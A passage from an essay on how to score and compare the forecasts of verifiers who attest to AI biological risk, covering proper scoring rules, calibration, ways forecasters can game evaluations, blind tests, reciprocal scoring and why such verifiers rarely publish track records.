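The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. P2 scores 0.3² = 0.09, P3 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and P4 scores 0.03² = 0.0009. The hedger who said 49%, 51% and 49% scores about 0.24 on each, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Squaring the gap may look like an arbitrary choice, but using the plain gap would reward exaggeration. A verifier that believes an event has a 70% chance expects an average gap of 0.42 if it says 70%, and only 0.30 if it says 100%. With the square, honesty pays. Let p be the probability the verifier believes and q the one it states. Its expected score is then

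p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The verifier can't change the first term of the second line, because q doesn't appear in it. The other term is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so any misstatement makes the expected score worse. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same two terms for the Brier score. A verifier whose actual estimate for P2 is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.25 if it reports 10% or 50%.

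A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating their true belief. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% fails this test, because the count treats 51% and 99% the same. A forecaster who believes 51% can therefore report 99% and still get the best expected score, just as they would by reporting honestly.

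The *logarithmic score*, also strictly proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The verifier gave 70% to the trial finding no significant benefit, so P2 scores 0.36. P3 scores 0.22 and P4 scores 0.03, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.69. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the total score by noting that adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the three events are independent, the verifier gave a 54% chance (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.97) to all three outcomes together, compared with 12.5% for someone who always said 50%.

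The two rules differ most when something rare happens. If a government did attribute an attack to AI help, a verifier that had said 3% would get a Brier score of 0.94, and one that had said 0.1% would get 0.998, almost the same score even though the first verifier thought the event thirty times as likely. Their logarithmic scores would be 3.5 and 6.9. A verifier that had said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success could offset. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two rules for rare events and suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. False confidence that nobody will attempt an attack is dangerous, so the logarithmic score seems better for predictions like P4, perhaps with stated probabilities limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

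The registry has to choose its scoring rule before the results come in, because the choice can change how the verifiers rank. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two forecasters. The first does at least as well as the second on the Brier score but worse on another proper scoring rule.

### Scoring a range

P1 is an 80% range of 6–25% for the share of the AI group that completes all three core tasks. The usual formula for scoring a range is the *interval score*, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. The penalty is the size of the miss multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability that the range leaves out. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each percentage point of miss adds 2/0.2 = 10 points to the score.

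If the trial gives 7%, P1 scores its width, 19. If the trial gives 30%, the range misses by 5 points, and P1 scores 19 + 50 = 69.

Because of the multiplier, a verifier expects a worse score if it states a range wider or narrower than it believes. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 10 if the result lies above the new top. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the verifier sees more than a one-in-ten chance of such a result. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so an honest 80% range leaves 10% on each side.

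The other verifier that wrote "limited help to novices" meant 3–9%. That range would score 6 if the trial result was 7%, far better than P1, and 216 if it was 30%. In a group of 77 people, the range scores better than P1 only if seven or fewer finish. Interval scores are in percentage points, so the registry should report them separately instead of averaging them with Brier scores.

### Comparison with a reference forecast

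The verifier's average Brier score for P2, P3 and P4 is 0.044, far better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. But always saying 50% is a weak baseline, because nobody thought there was a 50% chance that a government would attribute an attack to AI.

A *reference forecast* is a simple or independent forecast on the same question. Someone with only public information might have given the figures below after noticing that the 2025 trial found no benefit, that Anthropic had already reported bans, and that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet taken place.

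| | Verifier | Its Brier score | Public reference | Its Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, did not happen | 30% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.04 |
| P3, happened | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| P4, did not happen | 3% | 0.0009 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.044 | | 0.017 |

The verifier had read the developer's withheld results and still did worse than the reference forecaster on all three predictions. Three predictions are far too few to show that the reference forecaster is better, but they don't support the verifier's claim to special insight.

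P4 provides almost no evidence of how well any verifier forecasts. If no attack comes to light, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, 1% scores 0.0001, and a reckless 0% gets a perfect score. Waiting longer hardly helps, because even if the true chance were 3% every time, the long-run average would be 0.0291 for a verifier that said 3% and 0.0300 for one that said 0%. By comparison, if a single trial finds no significant benefit, the scores for P2 forecasts of 30% and 75% differ by 0.47.

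### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score measures *calibration* and *discrimination* together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. For example, suppose four of twenty trials with different models and tasks find a significant benefit from AI, and three verifiers each gave a probability of that result for every trial.

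| Verifier | What it said | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all twenty | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% for five trials, four of which found a benefit, and 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 60% for the four that found a benefit and 10% for the other sixteen | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Both are calculated by grouping the forecasts that gave the same number. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's number and how often the events in that group happened. The refinement part is the average variance of outcomes within the groups, so it is low if the forecaster has separated the events that happen from those that don't.

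Verifier A is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless to a developer that wants to know which models need stronger safeguards, because it gives the same forecast for all of them. It needed to know only the base rate, the share of trials that find a benefit. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is as well calibrated as one who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days.

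Verifier C separated the trials perfectly, but its probabilities were too far from 0% and 100%. A reader who noticed this could treat C's 60% as 100% and its 10% as 0%. Foster and Hart prove that such corrections can also work while the record is still growing. Each time the forecaster gives a number, the reader replaces it with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that number. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the calibration part. No relabelling can fix A's forecasts, because they contain no information about which trials differ from the rest. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

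### Choosing easy questions

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on the questions a forecaster answers. A verifier that chooses its own questions can get a good average without knowing anything. Suppose it has made ten predictions about trials and averages 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. It then registers ninety more, each giving a 1% chance that a government will attribute an attack to AI in a particular week. If no government does, its average improves from 0.25 to 0.025.

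A verifier can also fake calibration by choosing which questions to answer. It could register nine predictions that are sure to come true and one that is sure to fail, and give each a 90% probability. A calibration chart would then show a perfect match at 90%. The verifier's average Brier score would be 0.09, worse than the nearly 0 it would have gotten by answering honestly, but 0.09 still looks very good to someone who doesn't know how easy the questions were.

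Comparing a verifier with a reference forecast removes most of the reward for choosing easy questions, because the reference also scores nearly 0 on them. But easy questions can still hide a bad record. If a verifier does 0.10 worse than the reference on ten hard questions and equally well on ninety easy ones, its average disadvantage is only 0.01. Verifiers should therefore not choose the questions that make up the headline score.

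### Scoring forecasters only after disasters

People tend to discuss forecasts after a disaster, and seldom ask who predicted a year without one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines that show this pattern after financial crashes, storms and earthquakes. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, Italian prosecutors tried six scientists and an official for failing to warn the public. A court sentenced all seven to six years in prison, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

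Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show that checking forecasts only after extreme outcomes can favor a bad forecaster. They generated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasters. The first knew everything that could be known in advance, the second always predicted the long-run average, and the third, an "extremist", had the same knowledge as the first but added a large constant to every prediction. Over all cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96, so the extremist was by far the worst. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist was the best. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

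*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that checks its forecasts of strawberry demand only on days when the strawberries sell out by midday. A forecaster who expects this has an incentive to exaggerate the chance of a rush, since nobody checks the forecast if the rush doesn't come.

Suppose one verifier gives a 3% chance of an attributed attack every year, another gives 60%, and one such attack occurs in thirty years. In the year of the attack, the second verifier gets the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.94, and newspapers would probably interview that verifier. Over all thirty years, however, the first verifier has the better average, 0.03 against 0.35. A developer that quotes its verifier's record only from years without incidents is just as misleading, because a forecast of 0% scores best in those years.

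In the simulations, the dilemma disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, but biological attacks are not highly predictable. Some proper rules give more weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration, and they restore the correct ranking of Lerch and colleagues' three forecasters. In further tests, however, these rules were generally no better than the ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

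Grouping predictions by the probability the forecaster gave doesn't cause the same problem. A reader can fairly ask how often an attack followed when a verifier put the probability above 10%, as long as the answer includes the forecasts that no attack followed.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Verifier A needed the right base rate to be calibrated, but in theory a forecaster doesn't need even that. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about what causes them. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to be published.

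The forecaster must be able to choose its forecasts partly at random. If it follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Randomising stops the opponent from knowing the next forecast. The forecaster must also see each day's weather before forecasting the next day's.

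Hart's short proof treats this as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster knew how the opponent was choosing, it could announce the true probability of rain each day and would end up calibrated. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that one randomised strategy works against all of them.

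The guarantee needs a long record. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of at most 10 percentage points and 8,000 for at most 5. No verifier of biological risk will make that many predictions about trials, so the practical danger is the simpler trick of quoting base rates. But the theorem shows that calibration isn't evidence of knowledge, even with more data.

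*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that an expert who knows nothing can also be very likely to pass many other tests, whatever happens. The result applies to pass-or-fail tests that are very likely to pass somebody who states the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. The test can't use what the expert would predict after data that nobody has seen yet. The result also assumes that there is only one expert, who knows the test in advance and may randomise, and that nobody has ruled out any pattern of events beforehand.

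A test can resist gaming if one of these conditions is dropped. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. The expert has to submit a complete theory at the start, with a probability for the next event after every possible history. A verifier would have to state its prediction after each possible run of trial results, including runs that never occur. Even then, Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that the test could reject an ignorant expert, not that it is likely to.

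*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) drops a different condition by allowing only theories whose patterns an expert could learn from data. The expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester has prior beliefs about how events might arise and accepts that, given those beliefs, a true expert will occasionally fail the test.

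An ignorant verifier can't always get the Brier score it wants, despite these theorems. If events are as unpredictable as coin tosses, no strategy can be expected to beat 0.25. Even a perfectly informed verifier can't be expected to do better, so a pass mark of 0.10 would exclude experts whenever the questions were hard. The theorems don't apply to a test with a fixed pass mark, but only because such a test violates their condition that experts must pass.

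Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a client who pays an expert a fee but fines him more than the fee if his theory fails a test. The client hopes that only real experts will accept these terms. But if people can pass the test without knowledge, someone who knows nothing about the subject will accept too, even if he judges every contract by its worst case. A government that licensed verifiers for being well calibrated would be offering much the same contract.

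### Testing forecasters against each other

Experts are easier to test when they can be compared with each other. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The test reaches any desired reliability within a fixed time and needs only the forecasts the experts actually made.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes the idea behind it, the likelihood ratio, which is the same calculation that compared the two yearly forecasts of epidemic risk. In the invented case, the public reference gave the full set of outcomes a 71% chance (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99) and the verifier gave it 54%, so the evidence favours the reference by about 1.3 to 1. This is very weak evidence, but over many predictions the ratio tends to grow in favour of an expert who knows the true probabilities,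 and an ignorant rival has no reliable way to prevent this. The logarithmic score measures the same thing, since the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of this ratio.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a different comparison, called *cross-calibration*, which checks whether each expert is calibrated on the occasions when the other experts gave particular forecasts. Verifier A, which said 20% for all twenty trials, passes an ordinary calibration test. It fails cross-calibration because four of the five trials for which B said 80% found a benefit, so A's 20% was badly wrong for that group. B passes because A's constant forecast doesn't divide B's groups of trials any further. Feinberg and Stewart show that an expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, while false experts fail in all but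 a mathematically small set of cases.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee doesn't apply when neither verifier knows the true probabilities, and no real verifier does. The one with the better score may only be less ignorant, but a reader choosing whose attestation to believe mostly needs to know which verifier is less wrong.

Someone other than the verifiers should write a common set of questions, and all the verifiers should answer them by the same deadline. Their answers should stay sealed until then, or a weak verifier could copy a strong one. The registry can then publish each verifier's score minus the average score of the others on the same question, so that a result nobody expected has little effect on anyone's published score. Suppose four other verifiers had given 20%, 25%, 45% and 60% for P2. If the trial finds no significant benefit, their average Brier score is 0.17, so the invented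 verifier's 0.09 is 0.08 better. If it does find one, the invented verifier scores 0.49 against an average of 0.42, which is 0.07 worse.

Subtracting the other verifiers' average score keeps the rule proper, because a verifier can't change that average by changing its own forecast. A prize for first place would not be proper. If ten verifiers all believe that P2 has a 30% chance and only the best score wins a contract, one that forecasts 0% will beat nine honest rivals 70% of the time. The registry should therefore publish the size of the differences in score and not name a winner.

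A scoring system also needs a rule for unanswered questions, or verifiers will skip the ones they find hard. The simplest rule is to score a verifier that doesn't answer as if it had given the public reference forecast, and to publish the share of questions it skipped. Some verifiers will have good reasons to skip a question, such as a contract to test the model it concerns.

The forecasts of the 2025 trial came close to this design. Parry and colleagues asked all 77 forecasters the same questions and ranked them on the 12 questions whose answers were known, using a score for ranges that rewards both accuracy and informativeness. But all 12 questions were about the same trial, so a forecaster who happened to guess right about its novices' ability could have scored better on several at once.

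Question writers should leave out questions with obvious answers. They could first ask a few outside forecasters and keep only the questions to which those forecasters assign a probability between 10% and 90%. This method selects questions by forecasts made beforehand rather than by what happened, so it doesn't recreate the forecaster's dilemma. It would exclude P4, which the registry could list separately without counting it in the headline score.

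## Building a record when few predictions resolve

Outsiders learn little from even a well-chosen set of questions until enough of them have answers. Suppose a verifier gives 80% to each of its predictions. If it is well calibrated, 80% of them come true, and if it is overconfident, perhaps only 60% do. A registry might want a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated verifier at most 5% of the time and catches this overconfident one 80% of the time. The number of independent predictions it needs is roughly

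n = (1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 29

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

With 29 predictions, the registry would call a verifier overconfident if 19 or fewer came true. A calibrated verifier would be called overconfident 4.9% of the time, and one whose predictions come true 60% of the time would be called overconfident 79% of the time. Smaller faults take much longer to find, and telling a success rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 109 predictions. Even at the two uplift trials a year proposed in the essay for METR, a verifier that made one prediction about each trial would need more than fourteen years to make 29.

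### Predictions that depend on the same trial

The obvious shortcut is to make many predictions about each trial, but they tend to succeed or fail together.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of n equally correlated outcomes has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if they were independent, so they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.2, 29 predictions about one trial are equivalent to 29/6.6, or about 4.4, independent predictions. Adding more predictions about that trial hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

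| Predictions | How they are spread | Equivalent independent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | All on one trial | 4.4 |
| 30 | Five on each of six trials | 16.7 |
| 55 | Five on each of eleven trials | 30.6 |
| 29 | One on each of 29 trials | 29 |

If the registry ignored the correlation and applied its 19-or-fewer rule to 29 predictions about one trial, it would wrongly accuse a calibrated verifier more than a fifth of the time.

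The value of 0.2 is an assumption, because the field has far too few resolved predictions to estimate it. At that value, the 12 questions on which Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters amount to fewer than four independent ones. The table also overstates how much evidence separate trials provide when they use the same model, because anything surprising about that model affects all of them and makes their outcomes correlated.

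### Questions whose answers the examiner already knows

A verifier can be scored right away on a question whose answer somebody else already has. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, used this idea in the 1980s to develop a method known as the *classical model*. Analysts ask experts about the quantities they want to know, which nobody can measure in time. They also ask *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts have or soon will. In a study of food poisoning, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the average of their central estimates was 533.

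For each question, an expert gives a low, a central and a high figure, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The expert gets two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If seven of ten answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, for instance, this score is about nine in a million. *Informativeness* is higher when the ranges are narrower. The analysts multiply the two scores, drop experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and weight the remaining experts' forecasts by the product.

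*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of accuracy at the 5% level.

An expert who fails that test may still discriminate well, as Verifier C did. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, imagines someone who gives chances of rain from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. It never rains when he gives less than 50% and always rains when he gives more. His forecasts are very poorly calibrated, but his Brier score of 0.08 is better than the 0.17 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get with the same spread of forecasts. A registry that uses the classical model should therefore publish the raw answers, so that readers can correct such a verifier's figures.

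Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether a good score on calibration questions predicts accuracy on other questions. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who perform well on calibration questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested these weights on questions that the analysts hadn't used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that removing a question favours the experts who had answered it badly, which biases the test against his method. He instead split the questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He calculated that the chance of such a result would be 0.0012 if the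 weights were useless, but this treats the two comparisons from each study as independent even though they involve the same experts.

Later tests favour Cooke's performance weights over equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. With more studies, Cooke and colleagues found that they did so in 42 of 49. The advantage comes from narrower ranges, since performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on statistical accuracy alone.

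Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are real. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each "expert" had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded the median of the shuffled results in about half of the 49 studies, but it did so in 42. They estimate that the differences may be noise in about a fifth of panels.

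This is fairly good evidence that skill on one question carries over to others in the same field and sitting. It is weaker evidence about skill on the forecasts analysts actually want, because the tests compare performance on some calibration questions with performance on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts can seldom check the forecasts they want. Cooke also helped produce most of the favourable results, though the data are public.

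For AI and biology, the best calibration questions would come from finished but unpublished studies. For example, once Active Site's team had matched results to groups, it could have given every verifier the same questions on one afternoon before publishing its paper. Ten questions would be enough to catch gross overconfidence. Suppose a scorer flags any verifier whose 90% ranges miss four or more of the ten answers. This rule would flag a verifier whose ranges contain the truth only half the time about 83% of the time, and a calibrated verifier only 1.3% of the time. But it would flag a verifier whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time only 12% of the time. These figures again assume independent questions, so the ten should come from several studies.

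### Tests disguised as ordinary work

People may take more care when they know they are being tested. Accredited forensic laboratories must test their analysts regularly, and the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) noted that analysts in every American crime laboratory knew when they were taking a test. Houston had started sending its own analysts mock cases that looked like real ones.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that the laboratory's case managers stand between the people who request a test and the analysts who carry it out. This lets the laboratory include mock cases in the analysts' work, because analysts who never deal with the police can't easily tell those cases from real ones.

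*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers examiners who judge whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners completed 51 mock cases containing 570 determinations, and none was unsatisfactory. But in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer, the examiner called the evidence inconclusive.

If the 570 determinations were independent, zero errors would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 0.5%. But each mock case contained about eleven determinations on average. With a correlation of 0.2 within cases, the 570 would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 1.6%. The inconclusive answers matter more, because an examiner who called everything inconclusive would also make no errors. Verifiers can avoid errors in a similar way with phrases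 such as "we cannot rule out significant help", so a registry should publish how often they decline to commit themselves as well as how often they are wrong.

Mock cases could also test whether a verifier becomes less certain when important results are missing. In a programme described by CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, the Houston laboratory inserted 376 fingerprints into 144 blind cases. Researchers then measured the quality of each print to see whether it affected the examiners' conclusions. Someone testing verifiers could similarly vary how complete each file is.

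An examiner could test a verifier blind by using an old evidence file. The examiner takes the results a developer had before a past trial, removes the model's name and sends the file through the normal channel. The verifier gives its usual judgement, including ranges for what a trial would find, and the examiner compares those ranges with the actual results. The trial's results must be unpublished, or the verifier might recognise the case. The examiner could also send the same evidence twice, months apart and under different names. This can't show that a judgement is right, but if the verifier reaches opposite conclusions, at least one of them is wrong.

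Disguising test files would be much harder than in Houston. A crime laboratory handles a steady flow of cases, while a verifier may read only a few files a year, often after weeks of discussion with a developer it knows well. Someone would also have to answer the verifier's follow-up questions about a model that isn't awaiting release. It would be more realistic to tell verifiers that some of the year's files are tests without telling them which.

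Harmless stand-in tasks let an examiner test a verifier without old files. The examiner could measure how much a model helps beginners with an undergraduate chemistry practical. The verifier would then get the kinds of evidence it normally sees, such as benchmark scores, expert gradings and chat transcripts, and predict how much the model helped. Because the task is harmless, anyone can inspect the evidence and the answer. The verifier would know it was being tested, so the test would show how well it can interpret evidence when it is trying, but not how carefully it normally works.

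### Questions that resolve within weeks

Verifiers could collect many more resolved predictions from their own routine work. SecureBio spent eighteen days testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and a verifier in that position could register a predicted range for each score before running the first test. Verifiers could also predict whether findings will replicate, such as whether a second group of specialists will grade the same answers similarly, or whether a difference found among ten volunteers will persist among fifty.

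Someone other than the verifier should grade the predictions, because a verifier that writes the test, predicts the score and marks the answers has too many chances to bias the result in its own favor. The predictions also need to cover many models, since predictions about a single model are correlated.

Predictions of benchmark scores mainly test whether a verifier understands how fast models are improving. That is useful to test, since most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were off by years in their predictions about the virology benchmark. But a verifier might predict a model's own score on the Virology Capabilities Test almost exactly and have no idea how much lower novices using the model would score. Predicting how novices with an LLM will score on a computer-based test is a useful compromise, because such a study needs no laboratory and still measures what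 people can do with the model.

### Predicting what another group will predict

None of these methods can score a forecast such as the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. *Reciprocal scoring* is meant to reward careful work on such questions by using other forecasters' judgement in place of the unknown answer. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. If everyone expects the others to look hard for the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

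Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with known resolution dates. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, about three and a half weeks ahead, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and Covid deaths in India. They randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups. One group was offered prizes for the best Brier scores, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group knew that its prizes would go to people drawn at random.

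On the main measure, the error in each person's central forecast, the first two groups were nearly equal (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better). Both did better than the third group, which scored −0.34. On a second measure, which used people's whole ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). Scoring people against skilled forecasters therefore seems to motivate them almost as well as scoring them against the truth, at least on short questions with plenty of public data.

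The weakness of scoring forecasters by their agreement with each other is that they can all make the same error. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two separate teams with strong records to forecast American Covid deaths, with and without various policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by how many deaths they would prevent in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Someone who had correctly expected far more deaths in 2021 would probably have scored lower than someone who agreed with the others.

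The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups both put the chance of a man-made epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If each group had been scored on how closely its forecast matched the other's, both would have scored well whether the true figure was 0.03% or 3%.

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know, whereas verifiers are useful because they have read evidence that others haven't. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that somebody in the other group will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But searching won't turn up results that a developer has withheld. The method would work for attestations only if both groups had read the same file, and even then the score would measure agreement about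 the file.

### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Every substitute for waiting for predictions to resolve depends on skill at one kind of question carrying over to another. Some skill clearly does carry over, over short periods. The 17 superforecasters in the experiment earned that title in an earlier tournament, mostly about world events, and they were the most accurate group on the ten new questions (−0.87). Some of their advantage may come from effort rather than skill. They typically spent 135 minutes on the survey, while the people competing for Brier scores spent 41, and they received $25 instead of $5 for taking part.

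Evidence about longer periods comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

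The experts and superforecasters nearly tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters only 9.7%. On green technology the superforecasters did better, though both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A verifier's score on AI benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to its judgement about laboratories.

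The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but didn't clearly beat the trend formula. A registry should therefore include such formulas among its reference forecasts.

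Correlations between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the accurate forecasters were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as the inaccurate ones. This doesn't prove that short-run skill fails to carry over to long-run forecasts, because nobody knows which long-run views are right. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of each person's skill, which would weaken any real correlation. Still, these results can't settle the argument over long-run risk by showing which side has forecast better so far.

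Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median biorisk expert gave 1%, a hundred times higher. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and they weren't a representative sample of the field. Williams calls it "an open question" whether the superforecasters' record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

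A verifier's record should therefore show the subject and time horizon of each prediction, so that nobody mistakes three-week forecasts of test scores for evidence about the next decade. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when researchers will be able to check whether the people who were most accurate over two or three years were also the most accurate over eight.

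## Why verifiers rarely keep track records

No verifier of AI biological risk appears to publish scored predictions of its own. A search of the list of posts on AISI's website, as of 25 November 2026, found no title or summary announcing registered predictions about biology or a check of earlier ones. A briefer search found nothing similar from SecureBio. Neither search covered RAND or CAISI, and a verifier may keep a private record.

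Verifiers keep records of how models perform. SecureBio has a public dashboard with more than three years of scores for models from nine companies. The dashboard shows how a model did on the Virology Capabilities Test, but not whether SecureBio had expected that score.

The nearest thing to self-scoring comes from AISI's work on hacking. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second about 5.9 times. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI published the revision openly, but it writes that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction", so there was no forecast to score.

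The scored forecasts in AI and biology came from survey respondents. Parry and colleagues collected their forecasts at the request of the team running the trial, not because a verifier wanted to test itself.

Any explanation of why verifiers rarely keep track records is partly guesswork. The best evidence comes from other professionals who make judgements about the future, such as intelligence analysts and political experts.

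### The risk of a number in print

People will probably blame a verifier far more for missing a real danger than for raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that an intelligence analyst who was wrong only once, but "missed World War III", shouldn't expect public acclaim, however good their average score.

A verifier can warn of a danger without publishing a probability, and it has little to gain by adding one. Suppose it thinks a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. It should then warn whenever it puts the chance of danger above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The warning "We cannot rule out serious help" is reasonable at both 5% and 60%, and no later event will show that it was wrong. But if the verifier publishes a figure of 5% and an attack follows, newspapers will quote it against the verifier, even though events with a 5% chance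 happen one time in twenty.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied political experts' forecasts since the 1980s. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events experts were 90% confident would happen did happen about 70% of the time. Nobody could have measured this overconfidence if the experts had used only words. In Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, Tetlock gives the example of a pundit who sees "a distinct possibility" that Hillary Clinton will win an election. People take the phrase to mean anything from about 20% to about 80%, the same range that Kent found among his colleagues, so the pundit can claim to have been right whoever wins.

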